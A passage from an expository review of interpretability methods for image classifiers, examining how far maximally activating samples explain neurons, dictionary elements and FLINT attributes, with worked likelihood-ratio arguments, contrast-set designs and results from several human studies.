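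Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, asked whether people understand the top samples of dictionary elements better than those of neurons. They selected 80 neurons from each of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and the older VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned a dictionary of ten elements from the layer's activations on these images, and kept the element that was most often the strongest. Participants made the same kind of two-way choice as before, and each participant saw samples for only neurons or only dictionary elements. The researchers recruited 481 people online for three experiments, and 129 to 133 completed each one successfully.

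| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| II, with matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
| III, with matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% |

Dictionary elements did better than neurons every time, by four to nine points (the margins here are 95% confidence intervals), and their advantage grew towards the deeper layers. They also mattered at least as much to the networks' decisions as the neurons did, so the researchers had not just replaced important neurons with directions that were easy to interpret but irrelevant.

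The second and third experiments matched the categories of the references because the original task has a flaw that Colin and colleagues call a semantic confound. If all the weak references show monkeys and one of the query images is a monkey, a participant can rule that image out and answer correctly without finding the pattern in the strong references. To prevent this, the researchers looked up the class labels of the strong references and searched the 400 least activating images for nine with the same labels. Where there were too few, they used broader categories, for example dogs in general instead of a breed. This worked for all but one unit, which they dropped. After looking through the resulting trials, however, they judged the control only partly successful.

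Given these results, some of the difficulty people had in the earlier studies may have come from asking about neurons, whose top images can mix several patterns, and not from using sample images as an explanation. The finding that models hardly differ also looks less certain. ResNet50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly when participants saw samples for neurons, but ResNet50 was ahead, 85.1% to 81.5%, when they saw samples for dictionary elements. ResNet50's patterns are spread over more neurons, which puts it at a disadvantage when people examine neurons one at a time. The nine-model comparison of 2023 also used only single units, so it could have missed such differences.

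Two features of the design make the advantage less general than it sounds. First, the researchers learned each dictionary from the top 300 images of one neuron and kept the element that dominated most of those images. This would tend to pick out the largest consistent group, and the task rewards consistency. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that dictionaries learned from a whole layer still need testing. Second, the strong query images came from the top of the ranking, as they had in 2020, so we can't tell whether the advantage would hold for the less extreme queries that caused so much trouble in 2023.

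### Naming a feature and predicting a response

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 16 people and, unlike the studies so far, asked them to say what they thought the feature was. The features were two units of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary by rewriting each activation pattern as a long list of scores, nearly all of them zero. Participants looked at the top images for each unit and wrote down what the images had in common. They then predicted the unit's activations on new images, on a scale from 0 to 2, for individual patches as well as the whole picture.

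Most participants easily named the features, calling one "branches" and the other "water". A language model that had read only text captions of the image patches gave similar names. Participants found it considerably harder to predict the activations. The average correlation between their predictions and the true activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and scores varied widely between participants. The language model, again using only captions, scored 0.66 and 0.88.

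Six of the 20 test images did not activate the unit anywhere. Only seven of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these, and according to Chiaburu and colleagues, these seven had written more detailed descriptions. With so few people and only two units, this is only a hint, though a plausible one. "Water" may correctly describe what the top images share but be too broad for people to tell which pictures of water the unit ignores.

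### What a correct choice requires

When Borowski and colleagues went through their results unit by unit, they were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly, and could not say why. One likely reason is that participants can make the right two-way choice without identifying the feature. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel give the example of a unit that responds to feathers, whose top photographs would probably show birds. If the query images are a bird in a tree and a lorry in a car park, a viewer will choose the bird whether they think the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws, greenery or blue sky.

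A program can also do this task without identifying the feature. Colin and colleagues describe how Zimmermann's group automated the task in 2024. The program measures how similar each query image looks to the reference images, and a simple classifier uses these similarities to choose between the two query images. It gave ResNet50 a score of 87.40% and VGG16 a score of 89.27%, and its results correlated strongly with those of the human participants. People may reason differently, but general resemblance is enough to get most of these trials right.

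The two-way choice therefore measures something closer to coherence, meaning how clearly the top images belong together and how easily a person can recognise another member of the group. Colin and colleagues define interpretability this way for their experiments. Coherence is useful to know because a unit is hard to explain by samples when its top images have nothing visible in common.

How strongly a high score suggests that viewers have found the right feature depends on the query images. Suppose the top samples share five properties, only one of which activates the unit, and each viewer settles on one of the five at random, so that a fifth of them find the right one whichever query images they see. If the strong query image has all five properties and the weak one has none, every viewer answers correctly. If the two images differ in three of the five, including the right one, three fifths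 of the viewers see a difference and answer correctly while the rest guess, which gives an expected score of 80%. If the images differ only in the right property, the expected score is 60%.

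## Why samples from similar-looking classes say little: the case of Fashion-MNIST

Nearly all pullovers in Fashion-MNIST have long sleeves. If the three pullovers that score highest on an attribute have long sleeves, that is weak evidence that the attribute detects sleeves, because three pullovers picked at random would probably have them too. A shared feature is informative only if it is less common among lower-scoring images.

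Parekh and colleagues did not test whether people learn less from samples when classes look alike, and their survey used only QuickDraw sketches, so the claim here rests on argument rather than experiment. Their examples show how the problem arises, and a short calculation shows how large it can be.

The classes also resemble one another, so comparing an attribute's samples from several of them often doesn't help much. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) gives this resemblance as the main reason the dataset is harder than MNIST. A network in the same paper sometimes mixed up sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, which the researchers took as a sign that it had found shoe-like features in all three. *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (2025) reports that a different kind of model had highly correlated internal codes for boots,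 sandals and sneakers. *DCNFIS* (2023), a paper by Yeganejou, Honari and colleagues about a classifier based on fuzzy rules, notes that only a vertical zip or a row of buttons distinguishes a coat from a pullover. FLINT's classifier also does worse on the clothes, getting 90.5% of them right, against 98.9% of the digits.

### Sleeves, heels and pen strokes

For attribute 24, the supposed detector of long sleeves, the list of classes it supports (pullover, coat and shirt) is more helpful than the pictures. A closed front is an unlikely explanation because coats open down the front, and a knitted texture is unlikely because most shirts don't have one. But the outline of a torso with an arm hanging on each side fits all three classes as well as long sleeves do.

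The list also gives limited information about the classes missing from it. "Dress" is missing, although some dresses have long sleeves. The attribute might give those dresses a low score, but it could also give them a high score without "dress" making the list, either because too few dresses have long sleeves to raise the average relevance for the class or because the weight connecting the attribute to "dress" is small.

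The heeled sandals that rank highest for attribute 5 are more informative than the pullovers, because flat sandals could have ranked highest instead. However, a heel also makes the sole slope, raises the back of the foot, and leaves an empty triangle under the arch. Heeled sandals generally have all of these features as well as the thin diagonal stroke that the synthetic visualisations point to, so the samples can't show which one matters.

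The samples work much better for the two attributes that support the handwritten digit "one", because the reader can compare the two rows of pictures. Both rows show single strokes, and the obvious difference is that the strokes are upright in one row and slanted in the other.

### What the number of pairs shows

The number of class-attribute pairs that pass FLINT's relevance threshold, 26 on the clothes and 14 on the digits, might indicate the size of the problem. Both datasets have ten classes, and Parekh and colleagues used the same number of attributes, network design and training settings for both. When they fitted interpreters to classifiers trained for accuracy alone, the numbers were 28 and 15, so the gap does not depend on training the classifier and the interpreter together.

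On average, a clothing class has 2.6 relevant attributes and a digit has 1.4, so a viewer has more attributes to tell apart within each clothing class. Because Fashion-MNIST has more class-attribute pairs than attributes, at least one attribute must support more than one class, as attribute 24 does. This is consistent with similar classes sharing attributes.

It doesn't show that the samples are less informative, though, and the number of pairs is a poor measure of how much classes resemble each other. On QuickDraw, whose classes include ants, bananas and lions, 24 attributes produced 24 pairs, although with a different network. Classes may also share attributes because there are too few for each class to have its own. When Parekh and colleagues allowed only four attributes for the digits, the attributes supported so many classes that their synthetic visualisations became a confusing mix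 of different patterns.

### How much three samples are worth

A likelihood ratio is a better way to measure what the samples contribute. It compares how probable it is that all three top samples have a certain feature if the attribute detects that feature with how probable it is if the attribute detects something unrelated.

Let p be the share of the candidate images that have the feature. If the attribute detects it, we expect to see it in all three samples, with a probability of 1. If the attribute detects something unrelated, each sample has the feature with probability p, and all three have it with probability p³. The observation therefore favours the first explanation by a factor of

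1 / p³

The shares in this table are invented for illustration. The last column gives the number of samples, all with the feature, needed to reach a factor of at least 20.

| Share of candidates with the feature | Factor from three samples | Samples needed for a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1.95 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 1.17 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 1.03 | 299 |

If a fifth of sandals have heels, three samples with heels are strong evidence that a feature responds to heels rather than to something unrelated. Someone who thought both explanations equally likely should now be 99% sure that it responds to heels. If 95% of pullovers have long sleeves, three long-sleeved samples should raise the same person's confidence that a feature responds to long sleeves only from 50% to 54%. Showing nine or 16 pullovers wouldn't help much, because it takes 59 to bring the probability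 that they all have long sleeves by chance below 5%, while two sandals are enough to do the same for heels.

The calculation assumes that, if the attribute detects something unrelated to the feature, the samples are independent with respect to the feature. Near-duplicates break this assumption. Suppose the top three samples are the same sandal in three colours. If the first has a heel, the other two must have one too, so the probability of three heels is p instead of p³, and the factor for p = 0.2 falls from 125 to 5. If each further sample is a near-copy of the previous one only half the time, the factor is about 14. Such near-duplicates are plausible in Fashion-MNIST because shops often sell a garment in several colours, which can look alike in small grey pictures.

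Attributes are also imperfect detectors. Suppose an attribute detects long sleeves, but other things also affect its score, so only 95% of its top samples have them. If 95% of all pullovers have long sleeves, three top samples with long sleeves favour neither long sleeves nor pullovers as the explanation.

Another problem is that viewers usually decide which feature to name after seeing the pictures. If they would notice any of 20 independent features, each present in a fifth of the candidates, then three random pictures share a particular feature 0.8% of the time, but at least one of the 20 about 15% of the time. The factor of 125 applies only to a feature the viewer had in mind beforehand.

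Samples from a uniform class can in principle still be informative, because sleeves vary in width. The top three of 6,000 pullovers might have exceptionally wide sleeves, and if only 5% of pullovers have sleeves that wide, the factor is 8,000. But viewers can recognise the sleeves as exceptional only if they know what ordinary sleeves look like, and a figure that contains only top samples doesn't show any. The difference may also be only a pixel or two in a picture 28 pixels wide.

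When the images in a class look alike, an exception among the top samples can be more useful than agreement. Suppose 5% of pullovers lack long sleeves, but only 1% of the top samples would lack them if the attribute detected long sleeves. A single pullover without long sleeves among the top three then counts against that explanation by a factor of about five. Three pullovers with long sleeves would hardly support it, because nearly all pullovers have them.

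### Features that occur together

An unrelated feature is the easiest alternative to rule out. A rival feature that the top samples also share is harder, because it could equally explain their high activation. If a share q of the images with the rival feature also have the supposed feature, three samples favour the supposed feature over the rival by a factor of only 1/q³.

This explains why the samples of attribute 5 are informative about heels but not about which part of the heel matters. Heels may be uncommon among sandals, but almost every sandal with a thin diagonal stroke at the back has one. In that case q is close to 1, so the factor is also close to 1, and adding more heeled sandals barely changes it.

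Ranking the images of all classes together helps only partly, for the same reason. If long sleeves appear on every pullover and coat, 80% of shirts, 30% of dresses and nothing else, they appear in 31% of the dataset. Three top samples with long sleeves then raise the odds of "long sleeves" over an unrelated feature by a factor of 34. This improves on 1.17 because shoes, bags and trousers could have ranked highest but did not.

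But garments with long sleeves also tend to fill a large part of the frame and have a wide outline, since the sleeves hang beside the torso. If 90% of the images with this outline have long sleeves, three samples with long sleeves favour sleeves over the outline as the explanation by a factor of only 1.4. A larger probe set of the same kind of clothes would not change this, because the sleeves and the outline would still occur together.

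Outline and filled area are both plausible rival explanations. The prototypes of Li and colleagues, which kept the garment's contour but lost its details, suggest that a network can classify these pictures largely by outline. FLINT's decoder has to rebuild 784 pixels from 25 scores, and it makes a large error whenever it gets a large area wrong, so an attribute that recorded how much of the frame is bright would help to reduce that error. Parekh and colleagues saw an attribute carry this kind of extra information in QuickDraw, where the attribute for blotted textures also seemed to give the decoder information about whether the animal's head was on the right side of the picture.

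A network may even rely on something that a viewer would never think to name. Yeganejou and colleagues computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that count for or against a class, for a typical image of each Fashion-MNIST class. The maps for "dress" and "T-shirt/top" differ mainly in the pixels that count against the class. For the dress, these pixels form a long, nearly vertical line from the armpit to the upper hip, and the researchers concluded that whether a dress had long or short sleeves made no difference to the network. For the T-shirt, the line fades out around the middle of the torso, and a strong patch appears just below the end of each short sleeve, where a long sleeve would continue.

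If this reading is correct, the empty space below the sleeves helps identify a T-shirt. A person looking at three T-shirts would probably mention the sleeves, the neckline or a print first. The evidence comes from a handful of maps for a different network, so we can't use it to determine what attribute 24 detects, but it does suggest that the true explanation may not be among those a viewer considers.

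### A contrast set for "long sleeves"

To separate features that normally occur together, a researcher needs a contrast set, which is a collection of images chosen because those features occur apart in them. For attribute 24, the proposed explanation is long sleeves, and the main alternatives are the wide outline and the filled area. The table shows how the attribute's score should compare with its score on an ordinary pullover under each explanation. These are predictions, not experimental results.

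| Images | Long sleeves | Wide outline | Filled area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sleeved tops | Low | Low | Lower |
| Long-sleeved dresses | High | Low | Lower |
| Pullovers with the sleeves erased | Low | Low | Lower |
| Pullovers with an equal area erased inside the torso | High | High | Lower |
| Pullovers with the gaps between sleeves and torso filled in | Low | High | Higher |

Short-sleeved tops are the obvious first test, though only a high score on them would help to separate the three explanations, since all three predict a low one. A high score would count against long sleeves and point to something that short-sleeved tops share with pullovers, such as the neckline, the hem or the torso. The researcher should choose the images by eye rather than by label, because Yeganejou and colleagues show a long-sleeved garment that is labeled "T-shirt/top" and that their network took for a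 pullover.

Long-sleeved dresses can help show whether the attribute responds to long sleeves or to the garment's outline. If they score about as high as pullovers, the sleeves are the better explanation. A low score makes the outline more plausible, but the attribute might also detect sleeves only at a certain size and position. The program that prepared the dataset shrank every garment to fit the frame, so the sleeves of a long dress are smaller than those of a pullover and end higher up. If the attribute misses them for that reason, the description "long sleeves" is too broad, though not completely wrong.

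Erasing the sleeves means painting them black to match the background and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. If the score hardly changes, the attribute doesn't depend on the sleeves and the description is wrong. If the score drops sharply, the sleeves may be responsible, but the edit also narrows the outline and shrinks the filled area, and either change could have lowered the score.

The last two edits help to decide between these. The first erases the same number of pixels from the middle of the torso, leaving the sleeves and the outer outline intact. If the score stays high after this edit but falls when the sleeves are erased, filled area does not explain the score. Both erasures should also remove about the same total brightness. The second edit fills the gaps between the sleeves and the torso, turning the garment into a single block with the same outer outline. A score that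 stays high would suggest that the outline matters, while a drop would suggest that the attribute needs the sleeves as separate strips, or possibly that it detects the dark gaps themselves.

Edited pictures can mislead because FLINT was not trained on images such as a pullover with a hole in the middle, and it may react to the hole's sharp edges. Unedited pictures avoid this problem but differ from one another in many ways at once. If the dresses and the edited pictures both suggest that sleeves matter, the evidence is stronger than either result alone, because the two kinds of images are unlikely to mislead in the same way.

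Even a few contrast images can provide more evidence than many top samples. Suppose a long-sleeved dress has a 90% probability of scoring high if the attribute detects sleeves, and a 10% probability if it detects the outline. One high-scoring dress then favours sleeves over the outline by a factor of 9, and two independent ones by a factor of 81. In the earlier example, 59 pullovers gave a factor of only about 20, even though the alternative was an unrelated feature, which is easier to rule out. The researcher should set the threshold for a high score, such as the median score for pullovers, before looking at the results.

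### Recognising an uninformative set

A contrast set takes some work to build, so it helps to know when the samples alone are not enough. The simplest check is to put the top samples next to the same number of random images from the same class. If a viewer can't describe a difference between the two rows, the top samples show what the class looks like but nothing about the attribute. The random row takes almost no work to produce, so papers that show maximum activating samples should include one by default.

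A stricter version is to shuffle three top samples with three random ones from the same class, then ask someone to pick out the top three using the proposed description. There are 20 ways to choose three pictures from six, so a guess is right 5% of the time. If all six pullovers have long sleeves, a person given the description "long sleeves" can only guess. "Unusually wide sleeves" might allow them to choose correctly. Success over several rounds would show that the description fits the top samples better than the rest of the class, although a description of another feature could pass the same test.

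For this purpose, random images are a better baseline than images from the bottom of the ranking, which most of the human studies used for comparison. Random pullovers show what an ordinary pullover looks like, while the lowest-scoring ones are likely to be oddities, such as sleeveless vests, that differ from the top samples in many ways.

A viewer can also compare an attribute's top samples with a typical image of the class. To represent each class, Yeganejou and colleagues use the medoid, the image with the smallest total distance to the other images in its group. If an attribute's top pullovers look just like the medoid, they probably represent the class too, and the viewer will learn little else from them.

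*Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* prints the average image of each class and the standard deviation, which shows where the images in the class vary. An attribute can rank one pullover above another only by something that varies among pullovers. If nearly all of them have sleeves of about the same shape, an attribute that detects sleeves might rank them by how bright the sleeves are. The top three would then be the pullovers with the brightest sleeves, and a viewer might notice only that they are bright.

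The garments are centred and similar in size, so a researcher can also average the top 100 pullovers and subtract the average of all pullovers. A difference concentrated along the sleeves would support a description that mentions sleeves, while an even difference over the whole garment would suggest that brightness affects the ranking. Three pictures are too few to average, because the peculiarities of each would still be visible.

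Another warning sign is that two attributes have interchangeable samples. On QuickDraw, attributes 1 and 23 both support the class "cat" and respond to similar patterns around the face and ears. A sketch of a cat normally has two ears, so pictures of cats can't easily show which ear an attribute responds to more. Parekh and colleagues found a possible difference only in the decoder's drawings with and without each attribute, which suggested that attribute 1 has more to do with the left ear and attribute 23 with the right.

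A program can look for such pairs by comparing the top 100 images for each attribute. In a class of 6,000 images, two unrelated rankings would share one or two of these by chance. If two attributes share 60, the samples will hardly distinguish them, whether the attributes are duplicates or detect different features that occur together. A small overlap is less conclusive, because the two lists may contain different pullovers that look the same.

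An attribute with uninformative samples can still be important to the model. When Parekh and colleagues shuffled each Fashion-MNIST image's scores among the attributes, the interpreter's accuracy fell from 86.8% to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

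## Other ways the top of the ranking misleads

With photographs, which vary far more than the clothes in Fashion-MNIST, the top of the ranking often suggests a clear description that is wrong or that fits the first nine pictures but few of the others. Samples that all look alike are less misleading, because they leave the viewer unsure.

### Things that appear together in photographs

Rival features also occur in classes without a standard shape. People often photograph birds on branches, so a unit that responds to thin branches against the sky may have only pictures of birds among its top images. ImageNet makes this more likely because its classes are mostly objects and animals, so it is unlikely to include many photographs of bare branches.

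The unit may also respond to both things. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) made synthetic visualisations for the "fishing reel" output of CaffeNet, a close relative of the classifier AlexNet. When the starting picture contained a fish, the program raised the activation by drawing more fish instead of reels. Some training photographs in this class show a reel next to a fish, and the network had apparently learned to treat fish as evidence for a reel. Someone looking at the top photographs would probably name the reel and ignore the fish.

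A viewer should be suspicious when a second object or the same setting appears in nearly every top image. If the top images show birds on branches, for example, the viewer can go down the ranking to find the first picture with a bird but no branch, and the first with a branch but no bird. If a branch without a bird appears at rank 30 and a bird without a branch only at rank 5,000, the branch is the better explanation. If one of the two never appears, the probe set may not contain any such pictures.

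### Several kinds of preferred image

Some units respond strongly to several different kinds of picture. The main example in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* is the output neuron for "grocery store", which has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shop front seen from the car park. The nine images with the highest activation may show only one of these kinds.

A modest difference in scores can cause this. Suppose a class has 650 pictures of fruit and 650 of shop fronts, both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the average fruit picture scores one standard deviation higher. About two times in three, the top nine will contain no shop fronts, although half the pictures show one. The top 100 would contain about 12 shop fronts.

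Nguyen and colleagues propose sorting the images into groups before visualising anything. For an output neuron, the procedure is:

1. Take all the training images of the class, about 1,300 in ImageNet.
2. Run each through the network and record the 4,096 numbers in the layer just before the output.
3. Compress these to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images differ most, and then to two with t-SNE, a method that tries to place similar images close together on a flat map.
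4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of ten centres.
5. Average the 15 images nearest to each centre, and use the blurry result as the starting point for a synthetic visualisation.

For a neuron inside the network, the first step instead takes the 1,000 images, out of 50,000 validation images, that activate it most. For neurons in the later hidden layers, the second step uses the numbers in the neuron's own layer.

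The method's images for "grocery store" include rows of differently coloured produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of the building. For "movie theater", it produced the seats inside and the façade by day and by night. Earlier methods tended to mix such different views in one image.

A viewer who only wants real samples can stop after the fourth step and look at a few images from each cluster. But the neuron may not use everything that distinguishes one cluster from another. For example, one cluster of bell pepper images showed stuffed peppers, but the visualisation that started from the average of those images did not look like a proper stuffed pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the neuron may give the stuffing little or no weight.

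The number of clusters is also chosen by hand. K-means set to ten clusters returns ten even when the images are all of one kind, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open how to find the true number. For a class as uniform as the pullovers, the ten clusters might differ only in brightness.

Neurons in the first two layers of CaffeNet showed no noticeable variety in the images that activated them. From the third layer onwards, the kinds of image that activated a neuron differed, at first slightly in pose and colour, and in higher layers in the objects they showed. The risk of being misled by the top samples therefore seems to grow with depth, but the researchers picked the illustrated neurons by hand to show variety, so we can't tell how common the problem is.

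The top nine images can look consistent even when this failure occurs. A quick check is to draw 20 images at random from the top 1,000. If several don't fit the description, the unit may respond to a second kind of image.

### How much of a unit's effect lies below the top

Even a unit with only one kind of image at the top may do something else at lower activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect the top images account for. They removed the channels of ResNet-50 one at a time by replacing the channel's output with zero. For every validation image, they compared the network's prediction with and without the channel. The impact of the channel on one image is

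I = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2

ΔAcc is the change in whether the network gets the image right, as a fraction of all its correct answers. ΔL is the change in the loss on that image, as a fraction of the total loss. Both are the value with the channel minus the value without it, so a positive impact means the channel helped.

They then ranked the images by the channel's mean activation and defined the Top Impact of a share β of the images as

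TI(β) = (sum of |I| over the top share β) / (sum of |I| over all images)

If removing a channel affected every image equally, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of the effect. Suppose instead that there are ten images, and removing the channel has an impact of 4 on the most activating image and 1 on each of the other nine. The Top Impact of the top 10% is then 4/13, or 31%, close to what Oikarinen and Weng found for the average channel.

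| Most activating images | Share of all images | First layer | Last group of layers | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.74% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

A channel's top 15 images account for only about 0.25% of its effect, and most figures show fewer than 15. In the first layer, the top images matter only slightly more than any others.

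It is easy to read too much into these figures. Fifteen images out of 50,000 could never account for much of the total, even though each of the 15 matters on average almost nine times as much as a typical image. A channel that responded only to dogs would also have a tiny Top Impact for its 15 highest-ranked dog images, yet "dogs" would still describe every image it responded to. The measure shows how much of a channel's effect comes from images the viewer hasn't seen, but someone still has to look at those images to find out whether they fit the description.

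Replacing the output with zero may also exaggerate the effect measured on ordinary images. If a channel is moderately active on nearly every picture, the later layers rarely received a zero from it during training. Some of the measured change could come from this unusual input and not from the loss of any feature.

For some channels, the images further down the ranking differ in kind from those at the top. Oikarinen and Weng charted which classes produce which activations for two channels in the last group of layers. Channel 140 responds to birds at all activation levels, although the kinds of bird change. Channel 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Some of those animals may have been standing in snow, but no one who saw only the skiers would have predicted a response to dogs. Cases like this may partly explain why participants in the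 2023 study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel did much worse on less extreme photographs.

Some methods describe neurons by logical formulas of concepts. The original method, Compositional Explanations, looks for the formula that best matches a neuron's highest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) object that such a formula covers only a small part of what the neuron does. They cluster the activations into several ranges and find a formula for each.

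*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that masking the highest activations changes the network's predictions about as much as masking the other ranges. This counts against one possible defense of the original method, that a network uses only the highest activations and treats the rest as noise. Some ranges do seem to carry little information, since they received formulas such as "Sky OR Blue" that were the same for most neurons. The thesis calls these activations unspecialized and considers them less important than the others. A moderate activation can therefore reflect a second role of the unit, like the dogs of channel 136, or only a blue background.

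To notice a change of role, a viewer needs to see a few lower-ranked images beside the top ones, with the activation printed under each. If the description stops fitting while the activations are still well above those of a typical image, the top samples show only part of what the neuron or attribute represents.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Rows of fruit and a shop front belong to the same class, but no obvious name covers both skiers and dogs. Some units may respond to unrelated things.

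It is hard to be sure that a particular unit is of this sort. Nguyen and colleagues found a neuron in a late hidden layer of CaffeNet whose visualisation looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. Its top 15 images included both, along with whales and sharks. The neuron might combine several separate detectors, or it might respond to "something underwater". Two methods for tracing the activation back to the pixels did not settle which. A third possibility is that it responds mostly to blue-green water, in which case the animals and divers are incidental, like the bird on the branch.

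Superposition, the spreading of each pattern over several units, would explain such mixtures. If it occurs, some other direction in the layer's activations should be easier to understand than a single neuron. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested this on AlexNet with principal components in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*. A layer's first principal component is the direction along which its activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all earlier ones.

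An image with an extreme value in one direction is often extreme in others too. For this reason, one study replaced maximum activating samples with the image patches whose activations were closest to points spaced along each direction. These patches form a row that should change gradually from one end to the other. Each of 22 participants saw two versions of a row, one in the right order and one shuffled, and had to pick the one with a coherent progression. On average, they did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer, most clearly in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected ones.

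Dey and colleagues also found that 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance in the first fully connected layer's activity, while it takes 2,782 neurons to account for as much. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced the network's accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

Principal component analysis chooses its directions to capture as much variance as possible, so no 42 neurons could have captured more than its 42 directions. This makes the comparison with 2,782 neurons less impressive, though it still shows how widely the layer spreads its activity over neurons. The loss of accuracy is better evidence because the method doesn't select directions for their effect on accuracy, although removing more variance will usually do more harm.

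The user study also supports only a fairly narrow conclusion. A person can see that a row of pictures gets steadily greener without knowing what the direction represents in the network, and participants never had to name it. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by contrast, describes principal components as hard for people to interpret and calls this a major bottleneck. Nothing in the method makes a component meaningful. Components must also be at right angles to one another, so a layer can't have more of them than it has neurons. If the layer stores more patterns than that, some components must still mix several.

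A layer's neurons match more distinct visual concepts than random directions do. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes an experiment that randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer contains the same information, and the rest of the network can undo the rotation and give the same answers. But the number of distinct visual concepts that matched single units fell as the rotation increased. If meaningful directions were equally common everywhere, that number should have stayed about the same.

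These results suggest that neurons are better units to explain than random directions, but often not the best available. The results of Colin and colleagues for learned dictionaries also suggest this, although the small survey by Chiaburu and colleagues suggests that dictionaries don't remove the problems lower in the ranking.

A description that needs the word "or" is a warning sign. "Dog faces or arrays of dots" may mean that the unit has two meanings, or that nobody has yet found the property the two have in common. Looking for other units or dictionary elements that respond to only one of the two can help. If there is one for each, it is more plausible that the original unit has two meanings.

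### Attributes without a consistent pattern

Every attribute has top samples, even one that corresponds to nothing a person would recognise. Most of FLINT's attributes showed no consistent pattern when Parekh and colleagues trained it without the reconstruction loss.

These attributes still looked good by the other criteria, and each picture activated only a few of them. The problem would not have shown up in the training metrics, and Parekh and colleagues say they could judge the effect of this loss only subjectively, by eye.

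This is probably because the remaining losses reward any set of attributes that together reproduce the classifier's output. One attribute could respond to half of the cats and a third of the frogs, as long as other attributes covered the rest. Requiring the attributes to reconstruct the image discourages this, because an arbitrary mixture gives the decoder little information about what the image looks like. Parekh and colleagues describe the benefit as consistency and don't claim that reconstruction guarantees meaningful attributes.

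Having too few attributes causes a similar problem, even with the reconstruction loss in place. Suppose each handwritten digit activates either one or two of four attributes. There are ten such combinations, four single attributes and six pairs, so every digit can have its own. But each attribute appears in four of the combinations, so it has to respond to four different digits. Real scores vary in strength, which allows other arrangements, but each attribute still has to respond to several classes.

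Parekh and colleagues varied the number of attributes and measured fidelity, the share of test images on which the interpreter and the classifier predict the same class.

| Attributes | Fidelity on handwritten digits | Fidelity on QuickDraw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.4% | 19.5% |
| 8 | 97.5% | 57.6% |
| 24 or 25 | 98.8% | 90.8% |

On QuickDraw, four attributes are clearly too few, since random guessing among ten classes would agree with the classifier about 10% of the time. The digits are more misleading, because four attributes reach a fidelity of 87.4% even though their visualisations mixed too many patterns to be readable. Their reconstruction error on the training images was also higher, at 0.058 against 0.029 for 25 attributes. Eight attributes bring the fidelity within about a point of the full model but only reduce the reconstruction error to 0.053. High fidelity therefore doesn't guarantee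 that the top samples will make sense.

Parekh and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest number of attributes after which fidelity stops rising much, because more attributes leave a person more pairs to examine. Following this rule without question is risky, since for the digits it would favour eight attributes. The choice should probably take reconstruction error into account as well.

FLINT ranks samples within each class, which can hide an incoherent attribute. Three top samples from the class "three" look alike because they are all threes, and three from the class "eight" look alike because they are all eights. A viewer can detect the problem by comparing the two sets and finding nothing they share. If only one class is shown, the viewer can compare its top samples with random images of the same class instead.

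An attribute can also have clear top samples and hardly affect the prediction. Parekh and colleagues ran their shuffling test on the self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which also present concepts by their top training images. Accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points on handwritten digits, 0.3 on QuickDraw and 10.9 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 87.6, 74.9 and 76.6 for FLINT. In a self-explaining network, the weights of the concepts also depend on the image, so the weights can probably determine most of the prediction by themselves, regardless of which concept has the high score.

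### A different probe set

The top samples are the best matches in the collection searched. If the collection contains nothing the unit responds to strongly, the ranking returns weaker matches, which look the same on the page as strong ones.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares the automatic labels that neurons receive with two different probe sets. This is close to comparing the neurons' top images across probe sets, which no experiment described here does directly. The researchers labelled the neurons of a ResNet18 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They used Network Dissection, which compares the places where a neuron is highly active with the places where people have marked a concept, and names the neuron after the concept that overlaps best. They ran it once with the 19,733 images of the ADE20k collection and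 once with the 10,103 images of the Pascal collection.

Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels. Here are a few of them, followed by two that roughly agree:

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table | horse |
| 257 | tent | bus |
| 384 | washer | bicycle |
| 185 | chair | horse |
| 9 | plant | potted plant |
| 435 | runway | airplane |

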